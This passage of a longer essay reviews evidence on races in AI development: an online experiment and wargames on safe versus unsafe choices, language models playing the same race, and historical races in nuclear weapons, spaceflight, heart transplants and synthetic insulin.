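A careful project can slow its rivals only if they respond to what it does. The models assume how rivals respond, usually by having each project work out its best move. Experiments can record what people choose when speed is rewarded and working safely takes longer. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned Han's earlier theoretical race game into an online experiment, which 340 people completed.

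### A race for two pounds

Participants played in randomly matched pairs, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe took a company one step forward, and Unsafe took it one and a half. The two choices together also decided how many points each player earned in that round:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
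|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player an extra 1.4 points whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. At the end, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players got 50 points each.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 5%, 30% or 45% chance of losing everything. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings, risk and progress throughout.

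If both players make the same choice in every round, they can expect to earn:

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players who are always Safe do far better than two who are always Unsafe. But a player can beat an always-Safe rival by choosing Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race, that choice carries only a 10% risk, even when the maximum risk is 90%, and the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

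Losing the race can also be the best strategy. If the maximum is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe after that finishes half a step behind, avoids the risk of a setback and earns about 17 points. Matching the rival in every round earns only 7.

### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to affect how often participants chose Unsafe.

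The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and players' choice of gamble did not predict whether they chose Unsafe. This is surprising if players calculate their expected earnings, because two players who always chose Unsafe would expect to earn four times as much at 60% risk as at 90%.

The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the 10% group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and for paired players' influence on each other.

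### Copying a rival and falling behind

The other findings came from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. These findings are more tentative, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance.

The strongest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. For example, a player who has just chosen Safe might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival also chose Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe instead, that chance rises to about 65%. The p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.001 in one full version of the analysis and 0.002 in another, both below the usual threshold of 0.05.

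A different regression, which the researchers had registered to test risk attitudes, gives weaker evidence of copying (p = 0.057). It allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. Because the pairing was random, two players would come to resemble each other mainly by reacting to each other, so this regression may understate the copying.

Players copied both safe and unsafe choices, so a rival's Safe choice made a player more likely to choose Safe too. A careful project would hope its rivals respond this way. The players were strangers who couldn't talk or make promises, but they could see exactly what their rival had done.

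The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main estimate applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. Each step of lead then reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%, controlling for the player's first choice in the race (p = 0.048). Without that control, the reduction was 21% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

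These results are hard to interpret because players' choices also determine their positions. Each Unsafe choice gains half a step on a Safe rival, so people who are inclined to choose Unsafe tend to be ahead. This could hide a tendency for people to take more risks when they fall behind. A player's first choice is a rough sign of how inclined they are to choose Unsafe, which may be why the effect of falling behind looks stronger when the analysis includes that first choice.

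*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. But the rules guarantee a gap. Both players play the same number of rounds, and each advances one step per round plus half a step for every Unsafe choice, so an outright winner must have chosen Unsafe more often. Nobody could win through better ideas or more computing power. Because the rules build in the selection effect, the experiment provides no evidence for it. The results on copying and falling behind are evidence about race pressure.

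### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, also had language models play the race. They first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, could follow the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly and found the right payoff for a single round every time. But it was right only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race after a round, and 17% of the time when calculating expected earnings. Presenting the same game through different stories changed how often it chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of how it would trade safety for speed.

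These checks covered only Qwen. The comparison with people used seven other models, which may have understood the game better than Qwen did. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

GPT-5.4-nano was close to people on this measure, at 54%, but it responded to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race so far. The rival's last choice provided 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A careful rival would probably have influenced many of the people but had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano.

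Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time at all three risk levels. People's choices varied much more from person to person than most models' did from race to race.

Instructions affected the models' choices more than anything in the race itself. Pham and colleagues gave the models one of six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies hand such decisions to AI systems, how careful those systems are may depend largely on what their operators tell them.

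GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. However, each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs.

### Experts around a table

Role-playing exercises let players negotiate, lie, spy and attack, none of which was possible in the online race. Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 of the groups included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

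Four teams play the roles of the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research between projects. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator works out the consequences, often with dice. Research gradually unlocks more advanced AI, and when a team deploys the most advanced kind, a final roll helps decide whether it is safe. A game takes about four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

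No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. The companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was. They then put most of their research into capability and hurried to fill safety gaps just before deployment, or tried to get governments to pay for the safety work.

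Agreements to slow down or build the AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research secretly broke them. Some groups paused before anyone reached the most advanced level, and this often prevented a catastrophe, but players didn't wait once they had a system ready to deploy.

In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A leader therefore has to worry about being attacked as well as overtaken, and a war makes a safe outcome less likely.

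Careful teams could also win. When China won, the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as the game allowed, because players tended to portray the Chinese government as taking alignment seriously. But most players were from Europe or North America, so this reflects how they imagined China would behave.

The facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the study. They had completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and for most patterns they report impressions instead of counts. The rules also cause some of the racing, because they make companies pull ahead unless governments act early.

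The finding that nobody delayed deployment is harder to dismiss, because the facilitators offered the choice directly and many players already worried about AI safety. But a team that waits at the end of a long game may never find out what would have happened if it had deployed, and a bad dice roll has no consequences for players outside the game.

RAND's exercises are shorter and put players in charge of a government's response to a crisis. Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions in RAND's programme, using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one series, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their beliefs about the advantage of being first seem to have affected how willing they were to bypass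 those procedures, as the formal models would predict.

### From players to companies

The online race, like the model behind it, can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would hit them even if they lost the race. Participants also knew that the faster option was unsafe and could calculate the risk exactly, whereas a company may believe that its faster option is safe.

The copying result depends on players being able to see what their rivals do, which companies often can't. A company that wrongly believes its rival is cutting corners might cut corners too, a mistake that players in the experiment couldn't make.

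Participants decided alone, with two minutes for each choice and £2 at stake. A company's leaders have more time and far more to lose, and they answer to investors who may punish delay and governments that may punish accidents. These pressures could make a company more or less careful than the participants.

Role-players have another reason to race, because they are trying to act as a company would. Someone who expects AI companies to cut corners may do so in the game to play the part accurately. The results therefore partly reflect what informed people expect from companies. The games can still reveal dangers that a simpler model leaves out, such as an attack by the runner-up.

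None of these games measured how much difference competition makes, because every player had a rival. Unsafe also earned more points in every round, so some people might have chosen it just as often without one. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without Google, but an experimenter could easily have some participants play alone. Assigning head starts at random would also separate the effect of falling behind from the tendency of cautious players to fall behind.

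## Who won earlier races between governments?

Governments racing to build the atomic bomb or reach the Moon had far more at stake than the players in these experiments, and they left records of their precautions and of who finished first. The useful questions about each race are which precaution was available, who took it, whether skipping it saved time, and what happened afterwards.

Famous races are a biased sample, because people remember contests with a winner and forget technologies that governments considered and dropped. If all the governments involved sometimes stop out of caution, those cases rarely count as races. Hindsight is also misleading, because a team that takes a one-in-ten risk of disaster will look careful nine times out of ten. The fair test of a team's care is what it knew when it made the decision.

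### The atomic bomb

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) compares the wartime projects of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. The American project was by far the largest. It cost $1.83 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, while the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. But the American project started slowly, spending only $15 million in its first three years of government support, under a badly run committee. It spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. That money let it try several ways of making a bomb at once. It also absorbed the British project, which was ahead on theory.

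The German project never had support on that scale. Its physicists measured the properties of graphite wrongly and concluded that they couldn't use it in a reactor, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet physicists made a different mistake about reactor design and corrected it only after spies reported what the Americans and British were doing. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project one to two years.

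The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Lack of money, the war and wrong measurements slowed the losing projects, and there is no sign that caution slowed any of them. The selection effect assumes that projects are otherwise equal. These projects were so unequal that the race provides little evidence for or against it.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

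The American project did take one precaution against a global catastrophe. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything ever before on Earth, and might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, and the physicists checked it at once.

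The fullest surviving calculation is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller from 1946, a year after the first test. It compares how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast electrons in the air radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. Wherever the physicists were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei would fuse practically every time they collided with enough energy. Even so, the calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees.

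A forum post from 2026, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, adds that nitrogen nuclei fuse at most half as readily as the report assumed, which would at least double the margin. A bomb would also have to heat all the air within 57 metres to that temperature, and the first bomb had roughly a hundred millionth of the energy needed. The Sun can sustain fusion because radiation escapes from it only with great difficulty, as Bethe explained in an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020.

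The post was a reply to Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who had compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Zhao said the scientists went ahead even though they thought they might ignite the atmosphere. This version of the story comes largely from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to the usual retelling, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

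Both figures are doubtful. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss and doesn't calculate a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the test would ignite the air. He worried that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might fail. If Compton did use a threshold of three in a million, it was less strict than it sounds. With about 2.3 billion people alive, it would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths.

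Still, the physicists could not rule out a mistake. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Ord compares the ignition calculation with the one for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that Los Alamos tested in 1954. The laboratory predicted a five-megaton explosion and got one three times as large, because it had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Physicists had spent much longer on the Castle Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and that the Castle Bravo mistake makes it hard to be confident that it was.

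He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, since secrecy ruled out review by outsiders. That would have taken a few more physicists away from other work, but probably wouldn't have delayed the bomb. The original check also caused almost no delay, because it took place in 1942, before most of the factories existed. The careful project finished first, but its precaution barely slowed it down. Compton said he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk ending humanity, but the calculation was reassuring, so he never had to choose.

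German scientists had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had not given him a final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control. Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star and sometimes joked about it. But he already thought that nuclear research had little to offer him, and what Speer told him confirmed this view, so Speer's account doesn't support the idea that Germany gave up the bomb out of caution.

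### Workers and neighbours

The American project was less careful about smaller dangers. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core by hand when he dropped one on it. This set off a brief chain reaction, and he died of radiation poisoning 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep it from closing, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. The laboratory banned doing such work by hand only after this second accident, and moved it to remote control.

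Working by hand was quicker, but people kept doing it after the reason to hurry was gone. The first accident came six days after Japan announced its surrender, and the second came nine months later.

The first bomb test, Trinity, also exposed people outside the project to radiation. Its fallout contaminated more than 1,100 square miles of New Mexico, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Six weeks later, a strip about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide was still fairly radioactive. The army had prepared to evacuate people in an emergency, but it kept the test secret and didn't warn those living nearby. The project did wait about 90 minutes for a storm to pass, but it couldn't easily wait longer because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked.

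The Soviet project treated people much worse than the American one did. When fuel in its first plutonium-producing reactor corroded in early 1949, workers pulled out the radioactive uranium and sorted it so that they could put the good pieces back. Many received large doses of radiation. That year the plant also began pouring radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that villages downstream used for drinking water. To protect workers from the danger of extracting plutonium, the Americans had built a plant that people operated from a distance, using an early form of closed-circuit television. But they too released radioactive material into the air and a river.

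These Soviet shortcuts probably saved time. A long shutdown would have delayed the plutonium for the first bomb, and proper waste storage would have taken time to build. The injuries didn't stop the work, because the government could replace workers and ignore villagers. The shortcuts might have saved the Soviet Union several months, but it still finished four years behind the United States.

### Racing a rival that had stopped

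Many of the American project's scientists joined because they thought Hitler might get the bomb first. Germans had discovered fission, and refugees from Europe especially saw no reason to think Germany had lost its lead. *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, on how this fear drove the scientists until Germany surrendered. Germany had given up building a bomb in 1942, but the Americans and British did surprisingly little spying on the German project until late in the war, so they kept racing for about two years after Germany had stopped.

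The fear also led them towards other weapons. In 1943, some leading American physicists began working out how to poison an enemy's food supply with radioactive material, because they thought Germany might be preparing to do the same. They stopped when further analysis suggested that such a German attack was unlikely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but in this case the danger came from not knowing them. Ord points out that knowledge could have been dangerous too, because if Germany had known in 1942 how much the Americans were doing, it would probably have expanded its own project instead of ending it.

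By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany had no bomb project worth fearing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had wanted to prevent a Nazi victory and now saw no purpose in his work. In March, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had shocked him by saying over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

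Rotblat asked himself why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, so momentum alone doesn't explain why the project went on, but it did not slow down when the danger that had justified the hurry was gone.

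The hydrogen bomb is a clearer case of race pressure, because advisers formally proposed restraint and the government rejected it after a rival's success. American physicists had known about the idea since 1942 but treated it as a long-term project. *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein, 2026) describes how a small group began pushing for it after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949. That October the committee, which was chaired by Oppenheimer and advised the government on atomic energy, recommended against a crash programme. Two members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

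Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, and the United States tested one in November 1952. American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet Union, which had started its own research before Truman decided. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a weakness to exploit. If he was right, the United States could not have slowed the Soviet project by setting an example of caution.

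American estimates of Soviet progress were wrong in both directions. In September 1949, the CIA circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had already tested one. A decade later, many American officials believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. By Ellsberg's account, the Soviet Union had four in 1961, while the United States had about 40. A government that used these estimates to match its precautions to its lead would have been too relaxed in 1949 and too hurried in 1960.

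### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and the first person, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. NASA, the American space agency, might have put a person in space first if it had been less careful. In January 1961, one of its Redstone rockets flew faster and further than planned with a chimpanzee on board. The rocket's designers insisted on another flight without a passenger, which went well on 24 March. Alan Shepard could have been on that flight, but he flew on 5 May instead, 23 days after Gagarin.

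Gagarin's full orbit would have remained a larger achievement than Shepard's 15-minute hop even if Shepard had flown first. But NASA missed the first human spaceflight because it ran a single extra test, and this is the closest these races come to a clean example of the selection effect. It doesn't show that the Soviet project was reckless. After several failures with prototypes in 1960, the project waited for two successful rehearsals with a mannequin before it launched Gagarin.

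The Soviet space project became less careful as it tried to stay ahead. The Americans were preparing a spacecraft for two people, so the Soviets fitted three cosmonauts into a capsule based on Gagarin's, which had carried one. To make room, the crew flew in October 1964 without spacesuits or ejection seats. They returned safely and the Soviet Union had another first, but anyone who knew the design could see that the crew could not have survived some kinds of failure.

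Haste led to deaths in both countries' space programmes in 1967. On 27 January, a fire killed three astronauts inside the Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn violently. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew couldn't open it against the pressure. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it. In April, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although all three attempts at an uncrewed test of the new spacecraft had gone badly, including one that ended in an explosion on the launch pad. Komarov died when his parachutes failed.

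Both dangers were visible beforehand. Engineers knew how things burn in pure oxygen, and the Soviet engineers had the results of their own failed tests. NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and changed the cabin air used on the launch pad. The Soviet project redesigned the parachute system and flew a series of uncrewed spacecraft. Both countries sent people up in the new spacecraft in October 1968, NASA about 20 months later than it had planned to fly Apollo 1 and the Soviet Union 18 months after Soyuz 1, so neither gained much on the other.

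The Apollo 1 fire probably delayed the Moon landing by less than 20 months, because other parts of Apollo were late anyway. The lunar lander didn't make its first test flight until January 1968. But if the purpose of hurrying was to fly Apollo 1 in February 1967, the shortcuts prevented that.

The American and Soviet Moon rockets are the best evidence on whether testing slows a project down. NASA built stands to fire each complete stage of its Saturn V without launching it. The Soviet N1 had 30 engines in its first stage, and its builders decided against a stand that could fire them all together. They tested sample engines from each batch and relied on launches to reveal problems with the whole stage. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed during the first stage's flight. The second launch destroyed the pad, less than three weeks before Americans walked on the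 Moon. The Soviet government later cancelled the rocket.

Leaving out the stand saved money and building time, but rockets were then lost to faults that engineers might have found on the ground. NASA's testing therefore probably saved it time overall. The Soviet Union also started later and spent much less. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, while the Soviet leadership didn't approve its own until 1964. With as much money as NASA, the Soviet project might have built the stand and still lost because of its late start.

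Race pressure affected NASA as well, and NASA won without testing everything it could. To save time, it flew all three stages of the Saturn V together on the first launch, in November 1967, instead of adding them one by one. That launch succeeded, but the second, in April 1968, suffered heavy vibration, and two engines shut down early. NASA found the causes, tested its fixes on the ground and put a crew on the third launch, which went round the Moon that December. It chose that mission partly because the lander wasn't ready and partly because it had intelligence that cosmonauts might go round the Moon first.

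Testing helped NASA reach the Moon because it made rockets less likely to explode. Storing waste safely would have protected the villagers on the Techa, but it wouldn't have helped the Soviet bomb work. Alignment is more like NASA's tests if a misaligned AGI wouldn't work, and more like safe waste storage if it would. Amodei and Yudkowsky argued over this question in 2013.

### How long were the leads?

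Nick Bostrom collected the dates of six strategic technologies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and estimated how far the first country was ahead of the second:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
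| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years between first and second place are typical. Such gaps are longer than a takeoff lasting days or weeks, and shorter than one lasting decades. In three of the six races, the winner would have come second if it had stopped for six months to take extra precautions and its rival had kept to the same schedule.

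Six cases are too few for a reliable average, and the numbers depend on what counts as finishing. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb doesn't match the dates beside it because it runs to a Soviet test in 1955. The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the 1955 test was more clearly a hydrogen bomb. Counting the 1953 test instead reduces the gap to nine months and the median of all six gaps from 20 months to six and a half. For intercontinental missiles, even the winner depends on the definition. The table's dates are roughly when each country had missiles ready for use, but the Soviet Union was the first to fly one successfully, in August 1957.

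The runner-up often had help from spies, published research or the news that it could be done, so the gaps don't measure how far behind it would have been if it had worked alone. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its atomic project immediately after Hiroshima. Ord estimates that even if an AI project had the security of Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. He concludes that an AI project can't plan to build a powerful system first and then use its lead to work out how to control it.

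The table also leaves out the longest leads, because it includes only technologies that both countries eventually mastered. For example, it omits landing a person on the Moon, which only the United States has done so far.

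## Who won earlier races in medicine and industry?

Governments racing each other often wanted only to reach a milestone first. A surgeon or a company usually needs more than that, because patients have to survive and customers have to keep buying. A race in medicine or industry can therefore have two winners, the first to show that something can be done and the first to produce a version that people keep using. A careless competitor might have a good chance of being first to show it can be done, but a poor chance of being first to produce a version that lasts.

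In each of the following six races, one or more competitors look careless, at least in hindsight. Races chosen this way can't show how often carelessness wins, but they give some idea of how much time it saved and how long the advantage lasted.

### The first heart transplants

In 1967 most heart surgeons expected Norman Shumway of Stanford University to perform the first human heart transplant. According to Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment*, he and his colleague Richard Lower had successfully transplanted a dog's heart in 1959. Shumway spent the next eight years in the laboratory, working out how to preserve a donor heart in cold salt water and how the body rejects it. On 20 November 1967 his team announced that it was ready and began waiting for a suitable patient and donor.

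Thirteen days later, Christiaan Barnard performed the operation in Cape Town, using the technique Shumway had developed. He had prepared much less than Shumway. *Christiaan Barnard* (Cooper, 2018) describes how Barnard practised on dogs but made little attempt to keep them alive afterwards, because he mainly wanted to perfect the surgery. He spent three months in Virginia learning how to control rejection in kidney patients, then went home and did a single kidney transplant. On the night of the heart transplant, his two main assistants had never seen one, even in a dog. He hadn't told the head of surgery or the hospital's superintendent what he was about to do.

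His patient, Louis Washkansky, lived for 18 days. When shadows appeared on X-rays of his lungs, the doctors couldn't tell whether the cause was rejection or infection. They guessed rejection and gave him more of the drugs that weaken the immune system, but he had pneumonia, and it killed him. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* (Brink and Hassoulas, 2009) calls this a lethal error.

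Barnard's short preparation may not explain the error, since Shumway's first patient, operated on 34 days after Barnard's, lived only 15 days. Edward Stinson, who assisted Shumway, later said that the man had been too ill for the operation. Barnard was also more cautious about the donor. He switched off her ventilator and waited for her heart to stop, with a state pathologist present. Shumway's team took a beating heart from a brain-dead woman before California law clearly allowed it, and the county coroner threatened murder charges.

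Barnard's later results were better than most. Four of his first ten patients lived for more than 18 months, and one of them lived for over 23 years. Of the 166 people who received a new heart anywhere in the world between 1968 and 1970, only 18% survived the first year. (Ten patients is a small number. A surgeon whose patients each had an 18% chance would see four or more out of ten survive the year about 9% of the time.)

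The more serious carelessness came after Barnard's success. Surgeons performed 102 heart transplants in 1968, many of them at hospitals that had done little research on rejection. An experienced heart surgeon could do the operation fairly easily, but keeping the patient alive afterwards was harder. As the deaths mounted, the American medical establishment called for a moratorium, and in 1970 surgeons did only 16 transplants worldwide. Stanford Medicine describes Stanford as the only major institution that carried on, but Brink and Hassoulas name four, including Barnard's own hospital.

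Shumway's research became more valuable after the rush ended. His team learned to detect rejection early by taking tiny samples of the transplanted heart. In 1974 Stanford reported that its two-year survival rate had risen from 26% to 40%, according to Dandel's *Transplantation versus Long-Term Left- or Bi-Ventricular Assist Device Implantation* (2022). By 1980 the team had also helped introduce cyclosporine, a much better drug against rejection. Stanford Medicine's *What happened next* reports that first-year survival had reached 80% by 2017.

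Barnard's shorter preparation helped him to be first, but so did luck. Stanford had identified a possible patient in October 1967, but the patient died before a donor could be found. If a donor had been found that month, Shumway could have been first even after all his research. Barnard also depended on that research, since without it he would have had to develop the technique himself. A careful project that publishes its methods can shorten the work of a less careful one, which was Bostrom's worry about openness in AI.

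### Insulin from bacteria

In the 1970s, people with diabetes relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Biologists had just learned to move genes between species, and several groups raced to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which would make the hormone cheaply.

The race began under unusual restrictions. Many biologists feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics, so in 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to the most worrying experiments. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, replaced the halt with safety rules. Anyone who wanted to clone natural human DNA needed a laboratory of the highest security level, known as P4, and almost all of these laboratories belonged to military germ warfare centres.

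Teams at Harvard and at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) planned to copy the natural insulin gene. Genentech, which the UCSF biologist Herbert Boyer had co-founded in 1976, decided to build the gene from chemicals instead. Stern (1995) explains in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that the NIH rules did not cover synthetic DNA, so Genentech could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. Its scientists first made somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, to test the method. They produced human insulin on 24 August 1978, and the company announced it on 6 September.

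The Harvard team had to take its work abroad. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, the team's leader recalls flying to England with "a laboratory in a kit" and working for a month at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. Everyone had to change clothes and shower on entering and leaving, and gas masks were kept in case of an alarm. The experiment failed because of a mistake the team had made before leaving home. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that a speck of dry rat DNA had got into the human material, so the team got the code for rat insulin. Had they been at home, they could have started again, but their month at Porton Down ran out.

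Genentech won the race for human insulin without breaking the NIH's rules, though a rival team at UCSF did break them. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher on the UCSF team, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria) that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, accepts that Ullrich made an honest mistake but notes that the team kept working with the clones for about a month after discovering it. The team then destroyed them and published a repeat of the experiment with a certified plasmid. The breach may have given the researchers some useful practice, but it did not win them the race. When Ullrich went to France in 1978 to work on the human gene, contamination spoiled that experiment too.

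An observer who spent three months in Boyer's university laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". This is some evidence of race pressure, although impatience with paperwork is also common in laboratories that aren't in a race.

In this race, the safer design was also faster. The NIH rules existed because natural DNA might carry something dangerous that nobody knew about. Genentech's scientists had chosen every letter of their gene, so that risk was much lower. Boyer chose a synthetic gene partly to avoid the rules, and Arthur Riggs, who worked on the gene, later said that the controversy had influenced the change of plan. The pause may even have helped make this route possible. Stern points out that while gene-splicing experiments were on hold, other biologists made rapid progress in reading and building DNA. One early synthetic gene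 had taken 24 researchers nine years, but by 1977 Genentech's collaborators could make one in weeks.

Yi argues that the outcome might have been different without the restrictions. That is plausible for Harvard. Stern thinks it might have finished about when Genentech did if the month in England had gone well. But Genentech had other advantages, including a method that was closer to a usable manufacturing process. Its scientists also had a single goal, while the university laboratories had to train students and answer wider scientific questions as well. In 1983 the drug company Eli Lilly began selling the insulin, which by 1995 accounted for more than 60% of American insulin sales.

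### The Comet and the Boeing 707

The British company de Havilland flew the first jet airliner, the Comet, in July 1949, and it began carrying passengers in May 1952. It was faster and smoother than any propeller airliner, and no competitor was close to putting a jet airliner into service.

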